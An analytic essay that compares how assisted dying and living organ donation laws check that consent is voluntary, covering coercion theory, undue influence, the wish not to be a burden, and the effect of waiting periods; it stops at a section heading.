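# Voluntariness Assessments in Assisted Dying and Living Organ Donation

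## What voluntariness means and where it is checked

Assisted dying is lawful medical help to die at a person's own request, whether the person or a clinician performs the final act. Living organ donation is the gift of an organ, nearly always a kidney or a lobe of the liver, by a living, healthy person. The two have separate laws and mostly separate specialists, but both require someone to establish beforehand that the person's agreement is their own. This inquiry is called a voluntariness assessment.

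Neither an assisted death nor an organ donation can be undone. Those closest to the person may also benefit if it goes ahead: an heir inherits, an exhausted carer gets some rest, or a brother comes off dialysis. Most relatives would never apply pressure, and many would strongly prefer that the person not die, but an assessor meeting the family for the first time cannot quickly tell which relatives these are.

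An assessor can err by passing an agreement given under undue pressure (a missed case), or by blocking a free agreement or delaying it until it is too late (a wrongful refusal). Stricter checks will tend to reduce missed cases and increase wrongful refusals, by amounts that are hard to measure. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) counts 22,535 requests that reached an outcome in 2024, and in 4,017 of them the person died of another cause first. Some of those people may have been in no hurry and others may have run out of time, but the totals do not separate the two groups.

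### Voluntariness, capacity and understanding

A decision is voluntary if it is free from coercion and undue influence. Coercion is control of a person's choice by someone else, typically through a threat. Undue influence is pressure short of a threat that leads a person to a decision that is not their own. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Understanding means having grasped what one is agreeing to, and a person with capacity can still lack it if they are misinformed.

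Voluntariness, capacity and understanding can each fail while the other two hold. A clear-headed woman with cancer who knows her prognosis and options may ask to die because her son has threatened to put her out of the house, in which case only voluntariness has failed. A man with delirium may make the same request after a careful explanation and without pressure, but he lacks capacity if he cannot weigh what he has heard for more than a minute. A healthy man may gladly offer his sister a kidney without being asked, but if he believes the operation carries no risk, he has not understood what he is offering to do.

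Much of the literature uses "voluntary" more broadly than this. *Assisted death in eating disorders* (Roff and Cook-Cottone, 2024), a review of cases and clinicians' reasons for granting them, counts a request as voluntary only if the person acts with deliberate intention, from authentic desires, with sufficient understanding and free from controlling influences. The Dutch regional euthanasia review committees (RTE) also use the term broadly. Their public guide to the law, *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*, distinguishes "internal" voluntariness, the ability to determine one's own wishes, from "external" voluntariness, the absence of pressure or undue influence from others. Internal voluntariness largely coincides with capacity. For organ donation, *Ethical Issues in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (Martinelli, Lumer and colleagues, 2024) divides autonomy into intention, understanding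 and "non-control", the last of which is voluntariness in the narrow sense.

The narrow sense is more useful for judging checks, because assessors can examine capacity and understanding through conversation but have to find out about pressure differently. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided capacity into four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to appreciate how it applies to oneself, to reason about the options and to communicate a choice. A doctor can test each with questions. Even so, Roff and Cook-Cottone report that clinicians often disagree when they judge the capacity of psychiatric patients without a standardised test, and that nobody has validated such a test for assisted dying. Voluntariness is harder to assess because it depends on what other people have said and done, usually elsewhere, and because a frightened person can still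 answer every question about diagnosis and prognosis correctly.

### From a first request to an assisted death

Oregon's law sets out its procedure in unusual detail. Under *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*, as published by the Oregon Health Authority, a patient first makes an oral request to the attending physician. The physician decides whether the patient has a terminal disease, is capable and is asking voluntarily, then explains the prognosis and the alternatives, including hospice care and pain control. The act does not require this conversation to be private, so relatives may be present. The patient may also communicate through someone familiar with their manner of communicating, who will often be a relative.

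The physician has no obvious financial stake in a single case, but personal values may still affect the assessment. Roff and Cook-Cottone cite research in which assessors' own values biased their judgments of capacity, and the same probably happens with judgments of voluntariness. The physician may also have known the patient too briefly to recognize a change in manner. According to Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), the median relationship between doctor and patient had lasted four weeks among those who died under the act in 2025, compared with nine weeks among those who died between 1998 and 2023.

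The physician must also recommend that the patient tell the next of kin. The patient may decline, though 94% of those who died in 2025 had told their families. Relatives may inherit or be freed from the work and cost of care, but they also lose the person. A relative may therefore have reasons to want the death, to oppose it, or both.

Next, a consulting physician examines the patient and the medical records and confirms in writing that the diagnosis is correct, the patient has capacity and the request is voluntary. If either doctor suspects that a psychiatric disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, a psychiatrist or psychologist must also see the patient. Two patients were referred in 2025. The statute limits the referral to capacity and mental disorder, so it does not safeguard against pressure from others.

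The Dutch committees want the doctor giving the second opinion to speak with the patient alone for at least part of the visit, and they want the doctor who will perform the euthanasia not to attend. In its annual report for 2025, the RTE noted that second doctors regularly failed to speak with the patient alone, and that on several occasions the performing doctor had been present.

The Oregon patient also signs a written request in front of two witnesses, who attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the patient is capable, acting voluntarily and not being coerced into signing. The attending physician may not be a witness. One of the two witnesses must not be a relative, an heir, or an owner, operator or employee of the facility where the patient lives or receives treatment. These are roughly the people who might profit from the death, but because the restriction applies to only one witness,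 the other can be the main beneficiary of the will. The act is stricter about contracts and insurance. It voids any agreement that would affect whether a person makes or rescinds a request, and it forbids insurers to make cover or premiums depend on a request.

After a waiting period, the patient repeats the oral request, and the physician must offer a chance to rescind it. Immediately before writing the prescription, the physician verifies again that the decision is informed. The act does not require the physician to check again for pressure at that point.

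Jurisdictions differ in whether a clinician must confirm consent immediately before an assisted death. In Oregon, patients take the medication themselves, most often at home, and no doctor has to be present. The Oregon Health Authority knows who was present at 310 of the 400 deaths in 2025, and in 65 of those 310, neither a health care provider nor a volunteer was there when the patient took the medication. A professional may have last heard the patient confirm the wish days or months earlier. Canadian law requires the person's consent immediately before the clinician proceeds, with one exception. People near death who have already passed the assessment and risk losing capacity before the chosen date can waive that final consent in advance. Health Canada counted 785 people who died under such a waiver in 2024. The waiver lapses if the person, having lost capacity, shows refusal or resistance.

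### From an offer of a kidney to the operation

A living donation usually starts in a family, before any clinic has heard of the donor. When someone's kidneys fail, a sister may offer one of hers, or a parent may mention that she could donate. A transplant can add years to the recipient's life compared with dialysis and restore some of the household's ordinary life, which also benefits a donor who lives there. Martinelli and colleagues cite early research in which donors had decided to give before they received any medical information. If that is typical, every later check examines a decision the donor has already made and quite possibly announced to the family.

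The donor then approaches a transplant centre, where a coordinator takes a history and arranges tests for compatibility and health. The staff want the donor to be safe, but they also work for a programme whose purpose is to transplant organs, and some may know the recipient as a patient. In his Nobel lecture, Joseph Murray, who performed the first successful human kidney transplant, between identical twins, described the ethical difficulty of subjecting a healthy person to major surgery "not for his own benefit".

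A psychosocial evaluation follows, usually with a psychologist, psychiatrist or social worker. The interviewer asks about the donor's motives and decision-making, mental health, personal and social resources, and understanding of the risks, along with any ethical or legal obstacles. Martinelli and colleagues find broad agreement on this content but wide variation between centres in who conducts the evaluation, when, and for how long. They also report that some donors play down past psychological difficulties, or withhold information, so that the team will accept them. The interviewer may be unable to tell whether a donor is hiding doubts because she badly wants to give or because her family expects her to.

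When a patient or donor does not speak the assessors' language, a relative can end up interpreting the interview. Martinelli and colleagues consider independent translators mandatory for such donors, and warn that even then the team cannot fully verify what the donor is told. Dutch reviewers were less strict in at least one assisted dying case, from 2022, cited in RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026). Someone close to the patient interpreted for her because she spoke neither Dutch nor English, and the committee still concluded that the request was her own.

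In the United States and the United Kingdom, the donor also meets a person whose job is to protect donors and who should gain nothing from the transplant. The donor signs a consent form with the surgical team and goes into hospital only after this meeting and the centre's final medical approval. The donor can still withdraw until the anaesthetic takes effect, although by then the recipient has usually been prepared for surgery and stands to lose the kidney. Armitage (2025), in *Serial Living Solid Organ Donation*, puts the donor's risk of dying around the time of surgery below 0.03% for a kidney and at 0.3% for a liver lobe.

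### The legal regimes in brief

Oregon's act dates from 1997 and covers adults whom two physicians expect to die within six months. Patients have not had to live in the state since 2023. The act protects physicians who comply in good faith and makes it a serious felony to coerce or unduly influence a patient into a request. The Oregon Health Authority must review a sample of the records each year and publish statistics. In 2025, 637 people received prescriptions.

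Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor performs it, meets six statutory criteria of due care and reports the death. The patient need not be dying and may be as young as 12. Under the code of the regional review committees (RTE), an oral request is enough, and it need not be long-standing if the doctor finds it unambiguous and consistent. There are five committees, and a doctor, a lawyer and an ethicist review each reported death afterwards. They consider whether the doctor could reasonably have become convinced that the request was voluntary, which is an easier standard to meet than a requirement that it actually was voluntary. The committees received 10,341 notifications in 2025 and found seven times that year that a doctor had not met the criteria, according to the health minister's letter to parliament (Hermans, 2026, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn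 en Sport*).

Canada has allowed medical assistance in dying (MAID) since 2016, under the federal Criminal Code. Two practitioners assess each request. People whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable fall under Track 1, which accounted for 95.6% of the 16,499 MAID deaths in 2024. Everyone else falls under Track 2, which requires a longer assessment and expertise in the condition causing the suffering. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) announced an October 2026 government bill that would let people with a disease such as Alzheimer's consent in advance to an assisted death that would take place after they lose capacity. According to the department's *Bill C-41* (2026), this would apply only in provinces and territories that pass their own legislation allowing it, and mental illness alone would still not qualify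 a person for MAID. Advance requests would be a large change for voluntariness assessments because an assessor could check the agreement only long before anyone acted on it.

All six Australian states have legalised voluntary assisted dying, beginning with Victoria, whose law took effect in 2019. Roff and Cook-Cottone summarise the common conditions as adulthood, residence and a prognosis of six months, or twelve for neurodegenerative disease in some states. Either the person or a clinician may perform the final act. An independent review board oversees Queensland's system. According to Queensland Health's *Voluntary Assisted Dying in Queensland Quarterly Report*, 567 people had a first assessment in the last three months of 2025, and 270 died. The two groups only partly overlap, so the ratio is not an approval rate.

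In the United States, the transplant hospital decides whether to accept a living donor. It must provide an independent living donor advocate, a professional who protects the donor and takes no part in the recipient's care.

In the United Kingdom, a regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, also reviews the decision. A trained independent assessor interviews every prospective organ donor on its behalf, checks for undue pressure, solicitation or coercion, and reports back. Armitage, who has given a kidney to a stranger, counts 938 living donors in the year to March 2024, 907 of them kidney donors.

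### Who is left to ask

Researchers can ask a living donor about pressure even ten years after the operation, but they cannot ask a person who has had an assisted death. Martinelli and colleagues describe interviews with 20 people who had each given a kidney to a close relative and later developed kidney failure themselves. These donors had more reason than most to say that somebody had pushed them into donating, but they denied having felt pressure and spoke of love and of their own will. Hindsight and loyalty to the family may colour such answers, and the sample is small.

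After an assisted death, the evidence comes from the doctors' forms, the medical file and the relatives, and so from people whose conduct is in question or who may have gained from the death. People who withdrew their requests for assisted dying, as happened with 692 requests in Canada in 2024, can still be interviewed for a while. They could describe the pressure they felt, but not the pressure on those who went ahead. Conclusions about both practices therefore have to rely partly on evidence from donation. Applying that evidence to assisted dying carries some risk, because a donor expects to go on living with the family afterwards.

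Seven kinds of check recur across these regimes, and no regime uses all of them.

1. The person asks more than once, often with a waiting period in between, to show that the wish lasts.
2. A second assessor examines the person and reaches a separate opinion.
3. A donor advocate looks after the donor's interests while a different team cares for the recipient.
4. An outside panel or regulator approves the case before it can go ahead.
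5. An interviewer sees the person in private and asks about pressure from family or others.
6. The person can withdraw at any time, and a donor's team may give the family a neutral medical reason, known as a medical excuse, so that the donor escapes blame.
7. A committee or public authority reviews the records after the event.

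## When influence becomes undue pressure

Under Canadian law, a request for assisted dying must be voluntary and not the result of external pressure. In Victoria and Western Australia, the person must act voluntarily and without coercion. The American statutes also require freedom from undue influence. In *Meaningful protection or unacceptable risk* (2021), a law thesis comparing these safeguards, Okninski found no definition of undue influence in the American statutes. She argues that the term has no ordinary meaning outside the law, which makes it a poor test for a doctor to apply.

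A standard that allowed no influence would disqualify almost everyone, because people usually talk to their families before donating a kidney, and dying people usually consider their spouses. In *Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz*, an article on voluntariness in requests for assisted suicide in Germany, Braun, Henking and colleagues (2026) describe four ways one person can put pressure on another: threats, offers, interpersonal leverage and persuasion. They took the list from research on how psychiatric patients are pressured to accept treatment. Their examples are hypothetical because hardly anyone has studied such pressure in assisted dying.

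### Four kinds of influence, and hardship

Threats are the clearest form of undue pressure. Nurses might threaten to stop caring for a patient unless she asks for an assisted death, an example Braun and colleagues call drastic and possibly criminal. In donation, a business owner who needs a kidney might tell an employee to get tested or lose his job.

An offer leaves the person better off if they accept and no worse off if they refuse. Braun and colleagues are mainly concerned with doctors who mention assisted dying to a patient who has not asked about it. The patient may take this as a recommendation, or conclude that the doctors have nothing left to try. Lawmakers in Victoria forbade health workers to raise the subject unprompted, whereas under a 2022 Canadian professional guideline, doctors should raise it with patients who might qualify. Critics in Canada have also objected to cases in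 which people heard about assisted dying while applying to public agencies for aids such as a wheelchair ramp.

In organ donation, the obvious offer is money. Many philosophers hold that only threats coerce, but Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes two who disagreed. David Zimmerman thought an offer coerces if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers a poor wage while blocking other work. Joel Feinberg thought an offer coerces if refusing it would leave the recipient with an unacceptable outcome. On his view, a rich patient coerces a father by offering to pay for his child's life-saving treatment in return for his kidney, even if the patient had no part in the family's poverty.

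Interpersonal leverage is pressure that works through a relationship. Relatives can, for example, let a sick man know that they would be angry, disappointed or unable to cope if they had to keep watching him suffer. Donors have described similar pressure. Abdeldayem, Kashkoush and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Donor Motivations in Living Donor Liver Transplantation*, interviewed 193 people who gave part of their liver at one Egyptian hospital between 2003 and 2013. Almost all knew what their family expected, even when no relative had said it plainly, and four siblings admitted they were donating to avoid stress in the family.

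Persuasion means arguing for a choice with real or apparent reasons. A son may tell his mother, accurately, that her death would spare the family the cost of her care. A transplant surgeon may tell a hesitant brother that most siblings in his place agree to donate. Braun and colleagues cite studies of medical consultations in which a one-sided account of the options, or a remark about what other patients choose, could sway the decision. Persuasion is often harmless, and doctors need to give reasons for and against options to be useful, but patients give a doctor's recommendation unusual weight.

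A patient can feel pressured even if nobody intends it. Pressure can also push a person away from an assisted death, for example if a doctor threatens to stop treating a patient who keeps asking to die. Health Canada counts 55 people who withdrew a request in 2024 at least partly because people important to them did not support assisted dying. Some of them may simply have listened to their families and changed their minds.

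Braun and colleagues add a fifth factor, structural hardship, where circumstances create the pressure even if no one says anything. A disabled woman may ask to die because she cannot get care at home. In donation, the comparable hardship is the lack of any other organ. Egyptian surgeons could not transplant livers from deceased donors, so each of the 193 donations was the recipient's only chance of survival. Social expectations may also affect who comes forward. In that group, eleven wives gave to their husbands and no husband gave to his wife, though fewer wives may have needed a liver.

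### What makes a proposal a threat

A threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than some baseline unless they comply. In a 1969 essay that still frames the debate, the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two such baselines. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. The two usually coincide. For example, a passer-by normally does not get shot, and morally should not be, so "your money or your life" is a threat on either baseline.

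Comparing a proposal with what would normally happen can give a different answer from comparing it with what morality requires. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. In such cases, Nozick uses the course of events that the recipient prefers. Since the slave would rather not be beaten at all, the owner is threatening him.

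Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory of coercion sets two conditions. The proposal must be wrongful, typically because it would leave the person worse off than they are morally entitled to be, and the person must be morally entitled to give in. Kiener illustrates the second condition with someone who may damage a car to save his arm but may not kill to save his flowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought the baseline for judging whether someone is worse off depends on what is at issue.

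Braun and colleagues apply the definition to the case of a niece who has been paying for her aunt's care and says, in a conversation about assisted suicide, that she can no longer do so. They conclude that this is probably not a real threat unless the aunt has a moral right to the money, though the remark could still weigh heavily on her decision. Nozick's own rule seems to make it a threat, because the niece would normally go on paying, the aunt would prefer that, and she will be worse off without the money. But a threat must also be conditional, and a niece who has run out of money is not setting a condition.

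Small changes to the story matter. If the aunt had signed over her house in return for lifelong care, she would have a right to the payments, and "ask to die or I stop paying" would be a threat by either baseline. If the niece owes her nothing but uses the same words, she is free to stop paying, but she is using that freedom to extract a request to die. Some philosophers would call this coercion on the same grounds as blackmail. A person may report a crime, for example, but may not threaten to report it unless the offender joins a clinical trial. If the niece could easily afford the care but lies and says she can't, the aunt is deciding on false information.

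Feinberg's account depends on how harmful the aunt considers her alternatives and how much pressure she feels, not on a moral baseline, so the niece's innocence would not settle whether the pressure was undue. These factors are closer to what an assessor can observe. However, Kiener notes that philosophers who define coercion in non-moral terms often admit they need a further value judgement to say when it invalidates consent.

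Whichever account is right, the assessor needs to know what the niece promised, whether she can pay, and who else might pay. The assessor also needs to know whether her remark affected the aunt's decision. Coercion invalidates consent only if the person agrees because of it, and the aunt may have decided months earlier.

### Undue influence in law

Lawyers developed the doctrine of undue influence largely through disputes over property. English courts apply one test to wills and another to gifts made during life, as Perkins explains in *The Assisted Dying Bill* (2024), a solicitor's article on what a bill then before the UK Parliament could borrow from such disputes. Anyone who challenges a will must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that coercion or influence overbore the free will of the person who made it. Anyone who challenges a lifetime gift can either prove overt acts of improper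 pressure, which lawyers call actual undue influence, or rely on a presumption of undue influence.

The presumption of undue influence arises if the giver placed trust and confidence in the recipient and the transaction calls for an explanation. Both conditions probably hold when an elderly woman signs her house over to the son who manages her affairs. That does not prove that he did anything wrong, but the burden shifts to him to prove that there was no undue influence.

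Perkins would like assisted dying law to do something similar and presume influence in certain situations unless someone shows otherwise. Her reason is that people behave well in a lawyer's office and apply pressure at home. They may threaten to harm themselves or to leave, which a frail parent can find impossible to resist. With a presumption, nobody would need direct evidence of the pressure.

The doctrine does not transfer easily. Dying people usually trust whoever looks after them, and a request to die arguably always calls for an explanation, so the presumption could arise in almost every family with something to inherit. An innocent heir may find it hard to prove that he exerted no undue influence, and the patient may die before he can try. A presumption limited to warning signs, such as a new will in favour of the carer who arranged the appointment, might work. In donation, the recipient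 benefits most, and an employee's gift of a kidney to his boss needs explaining in a way that a mother's gift to her child hardly does.

Timing is also a problem. A court that learns of the pressure years later can still order the return of a house, so courts can do much of the checking in property cases after the transfer.

### The wish not to be a burden

Many people who choose an assisted death worry about being a burden on others. The Oregon Health Authority recorded concern about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers for 159 of the 400 people (39.8%) who died under the act in 2025. The share was 41.3% in 2024 and 45.7% over all years since 1998. In Canada, practitioners reported a perceived burden as a source of suffering for 48.4% of people on Track 1 and 50.3% on Track 2 in 2024, the latest year for which Health Canada has published figures.

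People who felt themselves a burden nearly always had other sources of suffering. Burden was the only source in fewer than five Canadian deaths, and one of only two in another 18. Health Canada also points out that people on Track 1 who felt themselves a burden had more sources of suffering on average, 6.8 compared with 5.1 for everyone else. Burden itself adds one to that count, and without it the averages are 5.8 and 5.1. A list of sources also doesn't show which one decided the person's choice.

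On one view, the wish not to be a burden is internalised pressure. Petersen and Dige (2022) quote two proponents of this view in *Critique of autonomy‐based arguments against legalising assisted dying*. Iona Heath thinks it is impossible to ensure that an apparently voluntary request is free of even slight coercion, because sick and disabled people easily come to believe they are an intolerable burden, and often are one. The request then becomes a sacrifice, which relatives or carers with something to gain may support. Ole Hartling fears that a right to die may become a duty to die.

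Petersen and Dige reply that other people's opinions influence everyone's decisions, and that the question is whether the influence is coercive or otherwise morally problematic. They cite data from Oregon and the Netherlands in which vulnerable groups were not over-represented among assisted deaths. That is some evidence against widespread pressure on the poor or disabled, but people outside those groups can feel pressure too. A prosperous, educated man can ask to die because his wife is exhausted. Their stronger argument is that patients who refuse life-prolonging treatment may also do so for fear of being a burden, yet hardly anyone concludes that they should lose the right to refuse it.

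On the other reading, concern for one's family is a value like any other. Petersen and Dige describe autonomy as acting on one's own values, reasons and motives. A woman who has looked after people all her life may care more about her daughter's next two years than about her own next two months. Dismissing that concern as pressure would treat only her selfish reasons as her own.

Both readings are probably true of different people, and sometimes of the same person. It would help to know where the belief came from and whether the wish persists after an offer of help. If a patient loses interest in dying once a paid carer takes over night-time care, the burden was the main reason for her wish. If she still wants to go ahead, the first reading is less plausible, though she may have absorbed the idea long before anyone offered help.

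### A parent who feels unable to refuse

All 29 parents in the Egyptian study, 21 mothers and 8 fathers, said their child was too young to die. A mother in this position might well say she had no choice. Philosophers and ethicists disagree about whether seeing no morally acceptable alternative to donation can itself be coercion.

Abdeldayem and colleagues think that the shortage of time, the lack of any other treatment and the donor's own moral principles put considerable coercion on the donor's will, and that a complete absence of coercion may be impossible to prove. They are using "coercion" broadly, since almost all theorists hold that only a person or group can coerce, not an illness. Nobody is proposing to treat the mother worse than she deserves if she refuses, and her desire to save her child is probably one of the wishes most fully her own. If surgeons rejected every parent who felt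 unable to refuse, they would turn away devoted parents.

So the illness alone should not invalidate her consent, but pressure from her family might. Her husband may have told her that he will never forgive her if the child dies, and she may still give the hospital the same answer as a mother whom nobody has pressured. Seven of the 193 donors said that refusing could damage their self-image and leave them feeling guilty. Yet all 193 described their relationship with the recipient as very close and very good, which would be surprising in any group of 193 families. They had been promised confidentiality, but they were talking before the operation to a hospital that could still turn them down.

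### Requests made because support is lacking

Press reports from Canada, cited by Braun and colleagues, describe people with chronic illnesses or disabilities who asked for assisted dying because of poverty, poor housing or the prospect of homelessness, and some of them received it. How often this happens is unclear. Health Canada's categories of suffering do not include poverty or housing. They do include isolation or loneliness, which practitioners reported for 21.9% of people on Track 1 and 44.7% on Track 2, though it was never the sole source of suffering in 2024. In Oregon, the financial implications of treatment were a concern for 6.0% of those who died in 2025, and half had at least a bachelor's degree. Braun and colleagues report that applicants in other countries also tend to be educated and fairly well-off, but this does not rule out a small number of desperate cases.

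Some ethicists regard these requests as tragic but autonomous and would respect them. A woman who has sought better housing for years, and understands that none is coming, may be judging her situation correctly. Refusing her request because others have treated her unjustly would leave her in the same housing with one fewer option.

Others argue that unjust conditions can themselves coerce, and Nozick's slave helps to explain why. If a disabled man has a moral right to home care, it is as irrelevant that he is used to going without it as that the slave is used to being beaten. A state that gives him access to an assisted death but not to a carer has left him worse off than he is entitled to be, and his request to die results partly from that wrong. Approving such requests may also make it easier for the authorities not to provide the care.

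This second argument is most persuasive where an identifiable agency has refused something the man was entitled to. It is weaker where nobody could supply what he lacks, or where no one has connected the missing care with his death. Even at its strongest, the argument supports giving him the care but does not settle what the assessor should do while he waits. Braun and colleagues want the assessor to ask about money, housing and care, and whether the person considers them decisive, to rule out a wish to die that results from missing help. They do not say what should happen when the help will stay missing.

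### A matter of degree and a yes-or-no answer

Braun and colleagues point out that voluntariness comes in degrees, but the assessor must still decide whether a request is voluntary enough. They do not set a threshold, and philosophers have not agreed on one. According to Kiener, some think the same conditions for coercion apply everywhere but are more demanding in some contexts than in others. For instance, a threat to break someone's window is wrongful but may be too slight to invalidate consent to an operation.

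Because a death or a donation is irreversible, there is a case for refusing a request at a lower level of pressure than would void a contract. This lower threshold would also lead to more wrongful refusals. A dying patient whose son keeps bringing up the cost of her care might be refused an assisted death because of his behaviour, even if she had ignored him.

In 2024, Canadian practitioners found that 45 people who asked for assisted dying had not made a voluntary request free from external pressure, and that 425 were incapable of making decisions about their health. Both numbers are probably too low, since a practitioner can stop the assessment after finding one criterion unmet. The difference may mean that undue pressure is much rarer than incapacity, or only that assessors seldom learn enough about the pressure to conclude that a request was not voluntary.

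## Repeated requests and waiting periods

Assessors cannot know what a patient's family says at home, but they can ask the patient again on another day. Many assisted dying laws therefore require a second request after a waiting period, and some also require the patient to confirm the request just before taking or being given the lethal drug.

Asking twice tests whether a wish lasts, without anyone having to judge the person's reasons. If a woman asks to die after three nights of uncontrolled pain and loses interest once the pain eases, requiring a second request shows that her wish was temporary. But if her son threatens her every evening, she will probably ask both times. The final confirmation shows only what the person wants at that moment, but it is the only check that can catch a change of mind on the day itself.

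### How long people have to wait

Oregon's act originally required 15 days between the two oral requests, and 48 hours between the written request and the prescription. Since 2020, patients likely to die before these intervals end have been exempt. California also began with 15 days between oral requests but cut this to 48 hours in 2022. Victoria's 2017 law required nine days between the first and final requests, with an exception for people likely to die sooner.

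In 2016, Canada required ten clear days between the signed request and the procedure. In 2021, Parliament abolished that wait for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable (Track 1) and set a minimum of 90 days for everyone else (Track 2), which assessors can shorten if the person is about to lose capacity. Belgium's 2002 act also requires a wait only if the patient is not expected to die soon, in which case at least a month must pass after the written request.

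Supporters of shorter waits argued mainly that people were dying, or losing the capacity to confirm their request, before the wait ended. The waiting periods are not directly comparable because they start from different events. Canada's 90 days start when the first assessment begins, and Parliament intended them largely to give assessors time to do their work.

### How stable a wish to die is

A waiting period can filter out passing wishes only if it outlasts them. Researchers have measured how wishes change over hours, weeks and months, but mostly in people who had made no formal request.

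Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, had 168 cancer patients in palliative care rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The median change was under 10 millimetres, whether the two ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 49 over a week and 68 over 30 days. So two ratings taken at random would usually be similar, but a patient at a low point in the evening might feel quite different by morning. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being best predicted the ratings. A weak will to live is not the same as a request to die, and only 29% of the patients admitted were both fit enough and willing to take part.

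More recently, Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, collected daily ratings of will to live from 107 hospital patients in Portugal and Spain for 30 days and fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. About three-quarters of the lines were nearly level, most of them at a high will to live. A level line can hide large daily swings, so this is compatible with the earlier findings. Among patients whose line sloped, time alone did little to help, since 23 were losing the will to live and only three were gaining it, even though all were receiving palliative care.

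The best-known evidence on whether patients change their minds comes from Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000), in *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide*. They interviewed 988 Americans whose doctors expected them to die within six months, then interviewed the survivors again two to six months later. Of 71 survivors who had seriously considered euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves, 36 no longer did. Another 29 survivors had begun to consider it. These 29 were more likely to be depressed or short of breath than other patients, but worsening pain made no clear difference.

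Emanuel and colleagues also asked carers about patients who had died. Of the three patients who had pursued death most persistently, one died by assisted suicide, one attempted suicide, and one made repeated requests that her family and physician refused. None of the three had been considering it at the first interview, so an early lack of interest is apparently no more reliable than early interest.

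People who ask for euthanasia may be more settled than people who are only thinking about it, but the evidence is mixed. *Death wishes and explicit requests for euthanasia in a palliative care hospital* found that only 6 of 61 patients who asked for euthanasia asked again during their stay. Euthanasia was illegal there, so some may have seen no point in asking again. By contrast, *Patient perspectives on advance euthanasia directives in Huntington's disease* cites research in which 87% of people who had written an advance request for euthanasia still held to it months before death. These people had presumably thought about it for some time before writing the request, so they are probably steadier than most.

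*The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die*, an interview study of patients with advanced disease, found that the wish could disappear when a patient's situation improved and return when the same problem came back. One man had told his wife that life was not worth continuing if his pain stayed as strong and constant as it was. For him, the length of a waiting period would matter less than how doctors treated his pain during it.

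*"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death* (Wilson Jones, 2026) makes a similar point about depression. Wilson Jones, a psychiatrist who has worked with dying patients for decades and opposes the assisted dying bill for England and Wales, cites a study of 92 terminally ill cancer patients. In that study, 47% of those with major depression had a strong desire for a hastened death, compared with 12% of the others. In her own practice, she writes, every patient who at first wanted to die stopped wanting to hasten death after receiving appropriate support. Her patients are a selected group, and her recollection is weaker evidence than a follow-up study. Still, if she is even partly right, a fortnight's wait with treatment is a very different safeguard from a fortnight's wait without it, and a law that specifies only the number of days does not distinguish between them.

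### How much a second request can filter

A simple model shows what to expect from waiting. Suppose that a person's wish to die is either present or absent on a given day, that it is present a fraction p of the time, and that it switches on and off at random. The number T, in days, sets how quickly today's state stops being a guide to later ones. The chance that a person who asks today would ask again t days later is then

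p + (1 − p)e^(−t/T)

The first term is the chance that the wish is present on a random day. The second is the added chance due to the wish having been present at the first request, and it shrinks as time passes. If the wish is present half the time and T is seven days, 93% of people would repeat their request after one day and 56% after 15 days.

These values of p and T are only illustrative, and the results from Emanuel and colleagues fit more than one choice. At each of their interviews, about 11% of the surviving patients were considering an assisted death. If every patient had the same 11% chance of considering it on any given day, T would have to be about 148 days for half of those considering it at the first interview to still be considering it an average of 125 days later. A minority of patients may instead have had a wish that was present half the time and came and went every week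 or so. That would also leave half still considering it after 125 days, and would produce roughly as many new wishes as lapsed ones, close to the study's 29 and 36.

| Days between requests | Wish switches quickly (p = 0.5, T = 7) | Wish changes slowly (p = 0.11, T = 148) | Constant pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| 15 | 56% | 91% | 100% |
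| 90 | 50% | 59% | 100% |
| 125 | 50% | 49% | 100% |

The two versions match at day 125 but differ widely at day 15. Emanuel and colleagues concluded that Oregon's waiting period is an important safeguard because of the instability they found. It may be, but interviews held months apart cannot show how many people change their minds within two weeks. The timing of assessments has also limited research on other end-of-life choices. According to *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, earlier reviews found care preferences stable because they drew on studies with only two assessments a short time apart. Studies with more frequent assessments over longer periods found that preferences change.

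In the model, lengthening the wait also has little further effect once t is several times T, because the two answers are then practically independent and a share p of people will repeat their request however long they wait. Asking more often filters out more people. With p = 0.5 and T = 7, 56% would pass a single repeat after 15 days, but only 41% would pass repeats on days 5, 10 and 15. Asking more often also causes more wrongful refusals. Someone who wants to die 90% of the time would have a 91% chance of passing the single repeat and an 85% chance of passing all three.

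Real waiting periods probably filter less than they do in the model. They set only a minimum delay, so a person who has lost the wish by day 15 can still make the second request on day 20 if the wish returns. People may also repeat a request partly because they have already made it. A man who has told his children, said his goodbyes and had two doctors visit him may find it awkward to say that he feels better.

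A patient under constant pressure is likely to repeat the request however long the wait, but some pressure is temporary. A daughter who has not slept for a week may say things to the patient that she would not say after a few nights' rest, and a delay gives a nurse time to notice and arrange help. Delay also gives a determined relative more time to pressure the patient. It is unknown whether delay more often relieves pressure or adds to it.

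### What Canadian outcomes can show

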